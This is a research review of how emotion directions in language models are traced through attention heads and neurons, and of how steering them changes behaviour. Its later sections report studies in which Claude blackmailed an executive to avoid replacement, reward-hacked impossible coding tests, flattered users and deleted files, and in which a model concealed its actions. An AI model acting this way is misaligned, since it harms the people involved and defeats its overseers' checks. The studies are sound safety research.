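Researchers trace the circuit around an emotion direction, down to individual attention heads and neurons, to find which parts of the model produce a strong projection on that direction and which later parts respond to it. Measuring the projection isn't enough to identify these parts.

### Writing to a direction and reading from it

The residual stream is a sum, so its projection on a direction is a sum too. If **u** is a unit direction, then after *k* blocks

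**u**·x_k = **u**·x_0 + Σ **u**·(output of each head) + Σ **u**·(output of each neuron)

leaving aside constant terms. A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP. It has a vector of input weights **r** and a vector of output weights **w**. It computes an activation *a* from the dot product of **r** with the stream, then adds *a***w** to the stream. The neuron writes to the direction if **w**·**u** is not zero, and reads from it if **r**·**u** is not zero. For example, if **u** = (1, 0), a neuron with output weights (−0.5, 2) and an activation of 4 lowers the projection by 2. It also adds 8 to the other coordinate, so it may have a second job.

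An attention head reads information from other tokens and writes it to the residual stream at the current token. For example, a head could attend to "horrible" because it is an adjective and copy its sentiment. Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. These neurons may erase information from the stream. If so, the stream's projection onto an emotion direction could disappear after later layers have used it.

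### Nine heads in GPT-2 small

Tigges and colleagues traced the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete their templated reviews, which end with "Conclusion: This movie is". They worked backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to a chosen later one. They began with four heads that each changed the gap between the positive and negative logits by at least 5%, then looked for earlier heads that those four depended on. With a lower threshold, they ended up with nine heads (7.1 is head 1 in layer 7, counting from zero):

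| Heads | Attend from | Attend to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | The second "movie" | The adjective and verb |
| 8.5, 9.10 | The last token | The second "movie" |
| 9.2 | The last token | The adjective, the verb and the second "movie" |
| 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | The last token | The adjective and verb |

Three heads write the review's sentiment at the word "movie", which has no sentiment of its own. Later heads combine this summary with what they read directly from "horrible" and "hated". The summary is a modest part of the circuit, since patching what heads 7.1 and 7.5 pass to 8.5 and 9.2 changed the logit gap by 7% and 4%.

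Tigges and colleagues tested the role of the sentiment direction by patching the circuit at the adjective and verb. Patching all directions reversed the model's preference in 97% of cases and reduced the logit gap by 75%. Patching only the sentiment direction reversed the preference in 58.3% of cases and reduced the gap by 54.8%, so most of the circuit's effect passes through that direction.

Tigges and colleagues studied neurons less systematically than attention heads, looking for those whose output weights align with the sentiment direction. One neuron in layer 3 responds to "hesitate" after a negation. In "I would not hesitate", it is activated with help from a layer 1 head that attends from "hesitate" back to "not" and a layer 2 neuron that responds to "not". Other neurons respond to "but" after "not bad", or to "however" after something negative. These examples suggest how negation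 can reverse a word's projection onto the sentiment direction between early and late layers, though Tigges and colleagues call them anecdotal.

### Summaries at commas

Tigges and colleagues call this storage of sentiment at neutral tokens the summarization motif. It was more pronounced in a larger model, Pythia-2.8b, on short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. The model had to predict how one of them feels about a gala. Some heads attended to the comma after "John hates parties," and wrote to the later tokens "John" and "feels". Other heads read from those two tokens to make the prediction.

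The researchers reversed the preferences by patching and kept the attention weights fixed so that the model couldn't attend to other tokens instead. Patching the words before the commas reduced the logit gap by 38%, and patching only the commas reduced it by 37%. Summaries also mattered more over longer distances. In a version with periods, patching the periods had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, it had 1.15 times the effect.

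A test on real reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank used only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%:

| Intervention | Accuracy | Share of above-chance accuracy lost | Reduction in logit gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ablate the sentiment direction at every token | 62% | 76% | 71% |
| Ablate it at commas only | 82% | 36% | 18% |
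| Replace the whole activation at commas with an average | 81% | 38% | 17% |

Chance accuracy is 50%, so a drop of 38 points is 76% of the largest possible drop. Ablating random directions at every token changed the results by less than 1%. The commas account for almost half of the loss in accuracy, but only a quarter of the reduction in the logit gap. Replacing the whole activation at commas hurt performance about as much as removing one direction there, so that direction seems to hold nearly all the information at commas that matters for this task. However, Tigges and colleagues used a direction from distributed alignment search, and a mean-difference direction might have had a smaller effect.

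Measuring sentiment only at "horrible" would therefore miss much of the information that Pythia-2.8b uses. The comma or period that ends a clause is a better place to measure the clause's sentiment, and the last token is a better place to measure the sentiment that the model is about to express.

Other models may store their summaries elsewhere. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) found that punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for GPT-2's performance in several layers. This was much less true of DeepSeek and not true of Gemma. However, *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that deleting commas, articles and other minor words consistently lowers scores on general tests of knowledge and long-text understanding. Neither result is about sentiment, so a researcher working with a new model should patch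 several kinds of token before choosing one.

### Circuits for six emotions

Wang and colleagues looked for the components behind six emotions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using replies that expressed different emotions about the same events. They scored each neuron by its average contribution to the layer's emotion direction, *a*(**w**·**u**) in the notation above. Including the activation *a* makes sense because a neuron that is aligned with the direction but rarely active contributes little. For a truth probe, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that choosing features by both activation and alignment with the probe changed the model's answers nearly three times as often as choosing by alignment alone.

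Wang and colleagues ranked heads by setting one head's output to zero at a time and measuring how much the projection onto the emotion direction fell right after that layer. They describe this as a causal test, but the residual stream is a sum, so the projection falls by exactly the amount the head had added. Both rankings therefore measure how much a component adds along the direction, not whether later layers use it.

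They then removed the top-ranked components in every layer while the model processed new events. In Llama, removing two to four neurons per layer sharply reduced the total projection, and removing more had little further effect. Removing random neurons had almost no effect. Part of the drop was guaranteed because they had selected neurons that raise the projection.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were less clear. Removing the top two neurons per layer had only 10% to 24% of the effect of removing the top 512, so the emotions don't depend on only a few neurons. For five of the six emotions, removing one random head per layer lowered the projection more than removing the top-ranked head. Removing the ten top-ranked heads per layer had a larger effect than removing ten random heads, but removing the random heads still produced most of that effect.

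Wang and colleagues assembled a circuit for each emotion in Llama as follows:

1. They averaged the emotion's directions from layers 21 to 25, where the directions are nearly the same, to get a reference direction.
2. They gave the stream a small push along the local emotion direction after one attention layer or MLP, and measured how far the final activation moved along the reference direction. They repeated this for all 56 attention layers and MLPs.
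3. They set a budget of ten components per attention layer or MLP, 560 in total. Each got a minimum number, and they divided the rest in proportion to the effects from the previous step.
4. They filled each place with the highest-ranked heads or neurons.

The circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (average overlap 0.056) but many attention heads (0.454). Wang and colleagues conclude that emotions have separate neurons and shared attention pathways. The overlap in heads is weak evidence for shared pathways, because each attention layer in this model has only 24 heads, so two random selections of ten from the same layer would share about four.

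### Circuits, steering and prompting

To control the model with a circuit, Wang and colleagues removed the emotion instruction from the prompt. They then added to each selected component the average difference between its activation for the target emotion and its average across all six. They compared this with ordinary steering at layers 11 to 20, at a strength of about 0.14 of the norm in each layer, and with the instruction "Always reply in" followed by the emotion. These are the percentages of replies to new events that expressed the target emotion, according to GPT-4o-mini:

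| Emotion | Llama: prompt | Llama: steering | Llama: circuit | Qwen: prompt | Qwen: steering | Qwen: circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | 100.0 | 93.3 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 0.6 | 18.3 |
| Sadness | 99.8 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 87.3 | 4.9 | 56.7 |
| Happiness | 97.5 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| Fear | 99.6 | 96.9 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
| Surprise | 97.5 | 67.7 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 92.6 | 94.8 |
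| Disgust | 99.4 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 3.7 | 100.0 |
| Average | 98.96 | 91.22 | 99.65 | 91.7 | 32.5 | 66.2 |

In Llama, the circuit intervention did better than steering mostly because steering did badly on surprise. The circuit intervention's lead over prompting was about 20 of 2,880 replies, which is too small to mean much with an automated judge. In Qwen, prompting clearly beat both other methods, even though Wang and colleagues doubled the strength of the circuit intervention.

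They suggest that safety training makes Qwen resist negative emotions. But Qwen replied angrily 96% of the time when asked to, so the training would have to block negative emotions induced by changing activations while allowing those requested in a prompt. The steering may instead have been too weak, since Sun and colleagues also had to steer Qwen models much harder than Llama.

The comparison also doesn't show that the circuit intervention works better because it targets the right heads and neurons. It acts on every layer, while steering acts on only ten, so its advantage may come from changing more of the model. Adding equally large changes to 560 random components and judging the resulting text would help settle this.

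### Good news and bad news at different depths

In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) asked which layers matter for positive and negative events. The study used three small instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B) and 100 sets of three messages about the same topic. In one set, the user has just been accepted into a dream PhD program, been rejected from it, or received an email about it.

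Venkatesh patched activations from the good or bad version into the neutral one, layer by layer, and measured

score = average log-probability of positive words − average log-probability of other words

for the first word of the reply. The positive words included "congratulations" and "thrilled", and the others included "okay", "noted" and "sorry". The layer with the largest effect was typically 53% to 66% of the way through the model for good news, but only 14% to 27% for bad news. The difference was highly significant in all three models.

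Venkatesh used a topic-controlled test to check whether the models respond to the outcome and not just to the subject of PhD programs. In 69%, 80% and 85% of sets, good news raised the score above the neutral version's *and* bad news lowered it. Venkatesh compares these figures with 50%, but a model that responded only to the topic would shift the score the same way for good and bad news, so it would almost never meet both conditions. The test therefore rules out a pure topic effect more firmly than Venkatesh claims. However, it measures the models' output without patching, so it can't confirm that the layers are right.

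A more serious doubt comes from Venkatesh's definition of the peak as the layer with the maximum change in score. Good news raises the score, so its peak is the layer where it has the strongest effect. But bad news lowers the score, so its peak is the layer where it has the least negative effect, unless the calculation ignored the sign of the change. The paper doesn't make clear whether the calculation did. Its heatmaps keep the sign, but larger peak effects went with more negative scores, as expected if the calculation ignored it.

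Steering supports the good-news result better than the bad-news result. Adding the good-news direction at its peak layer raised the score for 92% to 100% of neutral prompts. Adding the bad-news direction at its own, earlier layer had only a weak effect in the Qwen models.

If the early peak is real, vocabulary may explain it. Venkatesh notes that words like "rejected" and "failed" are distinctive enough for early layers to detect without much context. The choice of words used to compute the score may also matter, because most of the "other" words are neutral rather than sympathetic. Two alternative word lists gave similar scores, but Venkatesh didn't repeat the layer search with them. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) shows that the choice of measure can change which components patching identifies.

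### Why probes and patching disagree about layers

Probes usually detect emotions most accurately in the middle of a model or somewhat later. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), accuracy peaked halfway through Llama 3.2 3B and three-quarters of the way through Qwen3-4B. The peak is often broad. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports the best accuracy at layer 11 but similar accuracy from layer 8 to layer 17. These depths roughly match Venkatesh's peak for good news, but not the one for bad news.

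Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, trained probes on short scenes without emotion words, such as a table set for two beside an urn. The probes could distinguish emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly after 9% to 38% of the layers. Identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed was harder and worked best in later layers. Venkatesh also compared emotional messages with neutral ones, which might favor early layers. But that applies equally to good and bad news, so it can't explain the difference between them.

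The results also depend on which token is patched. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, patched the last token of prompts that asked for the emotion in a text. In Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models Venkatesh studied, patching began to transfer the emotion only at around layer 10 of 16. Patching only the output of the attention layers worked at layers 9 to 11, where the last token begins to attend to emotional words. Venkatesh's heatmaps cover every token, and the effects tend to appear around the words that describe the outcome.

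Both results can be right. Suppose that "rejected" carries the bad news from the start, and a head copies it to the last token at layer 9:

| | Probe at "rejected" | Patch at "rejected" | Probe at the last token | Patch at the last token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before layer 9 | Succeeds | Changes the reply | Fails | No effect |
| After layer 9 | Succeeds | No effect | Succeeds | Changes the reply |

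A probe at "rejected" still succeeds in late layers because information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer erases it. Patching that token in late layers no longer works because the head has already copied the information to another token. Patching *every* token at once would give the same result at every layer, since the patched activations are the only input to later layers. A claim that patching locates an emotion at a certain layer is therefore incomplete unless it also names the patched token.

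*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a similar mismatch in image models that count objects. In middle layers, patching image regions containing objects changed the count, even though probes could barely decode it there. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from those regions, but patching them had no effect.

Interventions at the last token tend to have larger effects in layers nearer the output. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find emotion features in Gemma-2-9B, then removed them from the last token. Removing the earliest features changed fewer than 20% of the model's correct answers, while removing those in the final layers changed up to about 80%. Across the seven models they studied, they also removed the features at one layer and restored those at the next layer where they had found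 any. This recovered 73% to 105% of the lost logit for fear and 51% to 75% for disgust, so the later features carry much of what the earlier ones contribute.

Removing one attention layer may not reveal its role if other layers can compensate. Keeman removed attention layers one at a time and tested accuracy on the scenes without emotion words. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 12 of the 16 layers reduced accuracy by more than 20% when removed, but none did in Gemma-2-9B. Gemma's attention layers must still bring the emotional information to the last token, so several of them can probably each do this.

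## Effects on an assistant's conduct and the claim of functional emotions

Steering can make Claude's text sound happier or sadder and change its stated preferences among activities. Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether emotion vectors affect more serious conduct, in situations where Claude could blackmail someone, cheat on a task or encourage a user's false belief.

### Blackmail and impossible code

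In the blackmail scenario, Claude plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. The emails reveal that the company will soon replace Alex with another system, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognized the test so readily that it never resorted to blackmail.

The cheating experiment used seven coding tasks with tests that no honest program can pass. One task requires a function that adds up a list of 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than Python's built-in function. The test lists happen to contain evenly spaced numbers, so Claude can pass with a function that checks a few entries and applies a formula, but that function will give wrong sums for other lists. Satisfying a task's checks without doing the intended work is called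 reward hacking.

These are the rates for one blackmail scenario and for the list task, with steering at 5% of the typical residual-stream norm:

| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Against "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Against "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across all seven coding tasks, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% to about 70% as the strength of the "desperate" vector increased from −0.1 to 0.1. Increasing the strength of the "calm" vector over the same range lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

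These effects are large for steering this weak. A strength of 0.05 is closer to the natural variation in projections than the 0.5 used in the preference experiment, which distorted what Claude wrote about the activities. The two vectors don't provide independent tests, however. "Desperate" is among the words that the "calm" vector makes least likely when projected through the unembedding, so steering against calm probably adds some desperation.

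The projections also followed events without steering. In one blackmail transcript, the "desperate" projection first jumped when Claude read Kyle's plea to a colleague to keep the affair secret. It was high again while Claude reasoned about the minutes left before Kyle would restrict its access, and while Claude decided to threaten him. In the list task, it rose after each failed test and fell once the shortcut passed the tests.

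Sofroniew and colleagues also ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each. The versions that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" and lower "calm" projections before Claude had written anything. With only six prompts, this pattern could mean that more threatening prompts raise both the "desperate" projection and the blackmail rate, so the steering results are better evidence of a causal effect.

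### Anger, sadness and a composed cheat

Steering towards anger increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate declined. At 0.1, Claude told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten Kyle with. Strong steering against calm often had the same result. The lower blackmail rate under extreme anger therefore doesn't mean that Claude behaved better.

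Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone can't explain the results. Agitation alone can't explain them either, because steering against nervousness increased blackmail. In those transcripts, Claude was confident and had few moral reservations.

The happy and sad vectors also serve as controls. They show that not every emotion vector raises the blackmail rate, so the rise to 72% is less likely to be a general effect of steering. But if vectors as different as happy, sad and calm all lower the rate, part of the fall to 0% with the "calm" vector may come from steering in general, which could easily disrupt a plan that the model carries out only 22% of the time.

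Steering can also change what Claude does without affecting its tone. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered towards desperation in the list task, Claude cheated, though its reasoning read as methodical and showed no obvious emotion. When they steered against calm, Claude also cheated, but with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. Someone monitoring only the text would have had much less warning in the first case.

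### Between flattery and harshness

Sofroniew and colleagues also measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or praise them when the facts don't justify it. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy, although calm looks safer in the other experiments. Steering against these emotions reduced sycophancy but made the replies harsher.

In one test, a user claims to paint events before they happen and is afraid of painting disasters. Without steering, Claude politely suggests coincidence and selective memory. With the "loving" vector at a strength of 0.1, it calls the paintings a "profound gift" and advises the user to paint hopeful scenes. With the same vector at −0.1, it rejects the claim more bluntly. With the "calm" vector at −0.1, it swears at the user, diagnoses a mental breakdown and demands that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

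*The geometry of yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests whether the trade-off between sycophancy and harshness exists in two open models, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B. It combines the vectors for happiness, love and pride into one direction. Steering along this direction increased sycophancy in both models. Steering against it made Qwen somewhat harsher but never had this effect on Gemma, so reducing sycophancy doesn't always make a model harsher.

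The post also tests whether a desire for approval explains why positive emotions raise sycophancy. In Qwen, a direction for approval-seeking and people-pleasing raised sycophancy from about 20% to about 80%. Without the component it shares with the positive emotions, this direction no longer raised sycophancy, and the replies stayed warm. The positive emotions still raised sycophancy without the shared component. This is evidence against the simplest approval-seeking explanation, but it doesn't explain why positive emotions have the effect.

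### A gloomier assistant

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, changed how strongly the emotion vectors were active in Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same vectors to compare the model before and after post-training. They measured the activations just before the reply, on neutral questions and on emotionally difficult prompts, such as one about Anthropic retiring the model.

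Post-training raised projections onto the directions for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad", and lowered them for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate". When asked about its retirement, the model before post-training responded that it would accept the decision and had no strong fear of being shut down, while the post-trained model responded that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence".

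The shifts followed nearly the same pattern for neutral and difficult prompts (r = 0.90 across emotions), but were somewhat larger for the difficult ones. Post-training therefore seems to have made Claude's replies more subdued in general, rather than sadder on particular topics. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest this may be a side effect of training against both gushing and hostility. Since the projection before a reply mostly predicts the reply's tone, a higher "gloomy" projection doesn't show that the model is unhappy.

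The comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in both models. Hollowell found that instruction tuning barely changed how Gemma's emotion vectors are arranged relative to one another, which makes this assumption more plausible. But the vectors could all rotate together without changing that arrangement.

### Blackmail in open models

A post titled *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* describes a similar experiment on Gemma 3 12B. Its author computed a "desperate versus calm" direction from 20 pairs of sentences and also recorded how often the output made sense:

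| Steering | Blackmail | Coherent output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calm, double strength | 0% | 73% |
| Calm | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, double strength | 0% | 7% |
| Four random directions, double strength | 0% | 0% |

The drop to 13% with fully coherent output is the clearest result. Each condition had only 15 to 20 runs, and the percentages fit 15, so the rise from 67% to 80% would be two more cases of blackmail. But if incoherent runs can't count as blackmail, all 12 coherent runs in the "desperate" condition ended in blackmail, which makes the effect look stronger. At double strength, the random directions destroyed the output while the calm direction mostly didn't, so the calm direction's effect differs from that of an arbitrary disturbance. There was no random control at the lower strength.

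Steering Gemma with a direction that predicted whether it was about to blackmail someone hardly changed its behavior, although that direction's cosine similarity with the desperate-versus-calm direction was about 0.75. The author tested the two directions at different layers and scales, and so can't tell whether their effects differed because of the emotional content or the settings.

*Gemotions*, a replication in Gemma 4 31B, is less conclusive. The blackmail rate was 86% without steering, 82% with calm added, 89% with desperation added and 91% with calm subtracted. The rates are in the expected order, but with 100 runs per condition, even the 9-point gap between the highest and lowest rates is less than two standard errors.

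*Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat*, a post on a much smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, reports a contrary result. Steering towards a mixture of calm and confidence raised cheating from 26% to 44% on one task. On another, it lowered cheating from 46% to 8%, but steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 0%, so the second result may be due more to steering disrupting the model than to emotion. LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post, and the two language models that judged the outputs agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating. Still, the post gives a reason not to assume that calm reduces cheating in every model.

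### When good moods do harm

In the same month as the Sonnet study, Anthropic used emotion vectors in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the model. The tests covered destructive actions during coding, such as deleting files without being asked. Anthropic cut off real transcripts just before the harmful step and had an earlier version of the model continue them.

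Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, while steering towards frustration and paranoia made them less likely. Even without steering, positive emotion vectors tended to be more active before a destructive action than before a pause to think. Anthropic's explanation is that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and deliberate, which reduces the risk.

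Calm may have different effects in the two settings, which would explain why this result seems to contradict the blackmail results. In the email scenario, calm removes the urgency behind an elaborate plan, while in the coding sessions it may remove the hesitation that would have prevented a mistake. Blackmail increased when Sofroniew and colleagues steered against nervousness, which fits this explanation. Nobody has tested the two settings together, but whether or not this explanation is right, making a model calmer isn't a general safety measure.

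Anthropic also checked whether Mythos Preview represented more negative emotion than it expressed. Across replies to 450 questions about the model's circumstances, the vectors' readings correlated with a language model's ratings of the text at 0.18 to 0.46, which means they shared about 3% to 21% of variance. The weak correlations could reflect unexpressed emotion, or errors in the vectors or the ratings. Some of the largest mismatches occurred where Mythos Preview described an emotion without expressing it.

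*Opus 4.7 Part 3*, a commentary on a later Claude model, warns against relying on such measures to judge a model's welfare, because a developer might end up optimizing the measures. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly worry that training a model not to display negative emotions might teach it to conceal them.

### Words, situations or emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues explain their results as character simulation. Before a model becomes an assistant, it learns to predict text written by and about people, and doing that well requires learning how emotions affect what people do. When Claude later plays the character of an assistant, the same representations influence how that character behaves. On this account, desperation makes blackmail more likely because desperate characters take extreme measures. The researchers add that emotion vectors are only one of many factors in such complex behavior.

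Sun and colleagues propose a simpler mechanism, lexical mediation. Adding an emotion vector raises the scores of some words and lowers those of others. If two kinds of reply typically begin with words that differ in valence or arousal, steering makes one beginning more likely, and the rest of the reply follows from it. For example, if an assistant starts 30% of its replies with words of agreement, and steering raises the log-odds of such words by 1, the share rises to 54%.

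Most of their evidence comes from refusals, where freezing the scores of 21 characteristic words greatly reduced the behavior, but steering still affected it. They also steered Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions in which the user first states an opinion. On political questions, the model agreed with the user 78% of the time without steering, 61% when steered toward lower arousal and 84% when steered toward higher arousal. Steering along random directions had almost no effect. On philosophical questions, the rate varied only between 65% and 71%.

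Lexical mediation doesn't easily explain these sycophancy results. The answer to a multiple-choice question is typically a letter, and the letter that matches the user's opinion can change from one question to the next, so a general preference for certain words shouldn't produce these results. Nor does it easily explain the cheating in the list task, where the text stayed composed. If the "desperate" vector worked mainly by making desperate words more likely, some of them should have appeared in the text. Less conspicuous words could still have led Claude to cheat, and freezing their scores while steering on the same task could test this. Sun and colleagues don't claim that lexical mediation is the only mechanism.

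Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests instead that the model may represent situations, such as being watched or running out of options, and that the emotion vectors pick up part of this because people describe situations in emotional language. If so, the "desperate" projection would fall when Claude finds a shortcut because the shortcut changes the situation, and no emotion would have caused the cheating.

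The difference between the "desperate" and "calm" averages could contain rule-breaking by people who have run out of options, as well as desperation, because the published example stories differ in both. In one "desperate" story, a man keeps pursuing a woman although he will be arrested for it. In another, a researcher who has lost his project sends copies of the work to his personal email. In the "calm" stories, people accept a cancelled party or a new position on the team and carry on.

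Some of Peiris's other arguments are weaker. Peiris argues that real desperation should have been visible in the text, but people can be desperate and composed. In one transcript, the "satisfied" projection rose as Mythos Preview presented a wrong proof of an unprovable inequality. Peiris considers this anomalous for an emotion, but a person who believed the proof was right would be satisfied too. Peiris also writes that desperation steering changed the tone but not the outcome, when in the list task it changed the outcome but not the tone.

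The tests Peiris proposes are more useful. Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features to analyze episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed its actions, but it didn't report emotion vector activations for those episodes. Peiris suggests measuring them. If the activations stay flat while features for concealment are active, monitoring emotions would miss some of the most worrying behavior. For reward hacking, Peiris suggests checking whether features related to cheating become active before the "desperate" vector does.

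Even these tests might not fully separate emotions from situations. Being desperate partly means having few options left, so a good representation of desperation should include the situation. A sharper test would compare characters who face the same hopeless situation with different emotions, and compute the vector from the difference.

### What "functional emotions" means

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" when a model expresses itself and behaves as a person with a certain emotion might, and when abstract representations of emotion concepts inside the model help cause this. A chatbot that printed "I'm so sorry" whenever a message contained the word "died" might meet the first condition but not the second.

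The researchers state that functional emotions don't imply any subjective experience, and they list several differences from human emotions. Claude has no heartbeat or hormones, and its emotion vectors don't form a lasting state. The same vectors also apply equally to the assistant, the user and a character in a story, whereas a person feels emotions from one point of view. But the researchers reject the objection that this is "just" role-play, because Claude does its work by playing the assistant, and whatever affects that character affects what the model does.

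### An objection from the biology of emotion

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (June 2026), the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross argue that this definition leaves out most of what emotions do. They say emotions have two core functions, which are to interpret a situation in light of a person's concerns and to reorganize how the person processes information and acts. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for flight. In their view, having an emotion doesn't require a body or conscious feelings, and a group of people can have a collective emotion.

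They find partial evidence for the first function, since Claude's vectors respond to what a situation means, but they consider the vectors too uniform. Brain-imaging studies have not found a consistent signature for each emotion, and the same event can frighten one person and excite another. A single, stable fear vector therefore seems to them more like knowledge of the word "fear" than an emotional process.

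This argument infers too much from the method. A mean-difference vector is an average over many stories, so the method produces one fear vector however much the individual activations vary. The vector's existence is therefore not evidence of either uniformity or flexibility. Measuring flexibility would require comparing how much activations vary within each emotion and testing whether that variation depends on how a character interprets the event.

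Goldenberg and Gross consider the second function more important. They point out that every pass through the network has the same structure, and conclude that emotion vectors influence the output as any other feature of the context does, without narrowing attention or speeding up decisions.

Although a model's structure is fixed, its attention heads compute attention weights from the activations, so a vector added in the middle layers can change which earlier tokens the later layers attend to. Whether fear makes a model attend more to threats is an open question, which researchers could answer by comparing attention weights with and without steering.

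A model can also take more or less time before it acts by varying how much reasoning it writes. In Mythos Preview, negative emotion vectors made deliberation more common and positive ones made it less common. This changes how the model reaches a decision, which is close to what Goldenberg and Gross ask for. But vectors for traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" had the same effect, so the effect isn't specific to emotions.

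*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, is more favorable to the idea of functional emotions. It argues that a system that can recognize when its approach is failing and change its strategy is better prepared for new situations than one with a fixed policy. Claude's behavior in the list task fits this description, although its new strategy was to cheat. But an ordinary program can also switch methods after three errors, so a change of strategy is not enough to establish that a system has an emotion.

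Duration is harder to establish. In another Mythos Preview transcript, a tool returned no output 847 times in a row, and the "desperate" projection gradually increased. This may have been a sustained reaction, or the vector may only have been responding to each new failure, since the problem continued throughout. A better test would introduce a threat early in a long task, remove it, and measure whether attention, deliberation and choices change together, outlast the threat and gradually return to normal.
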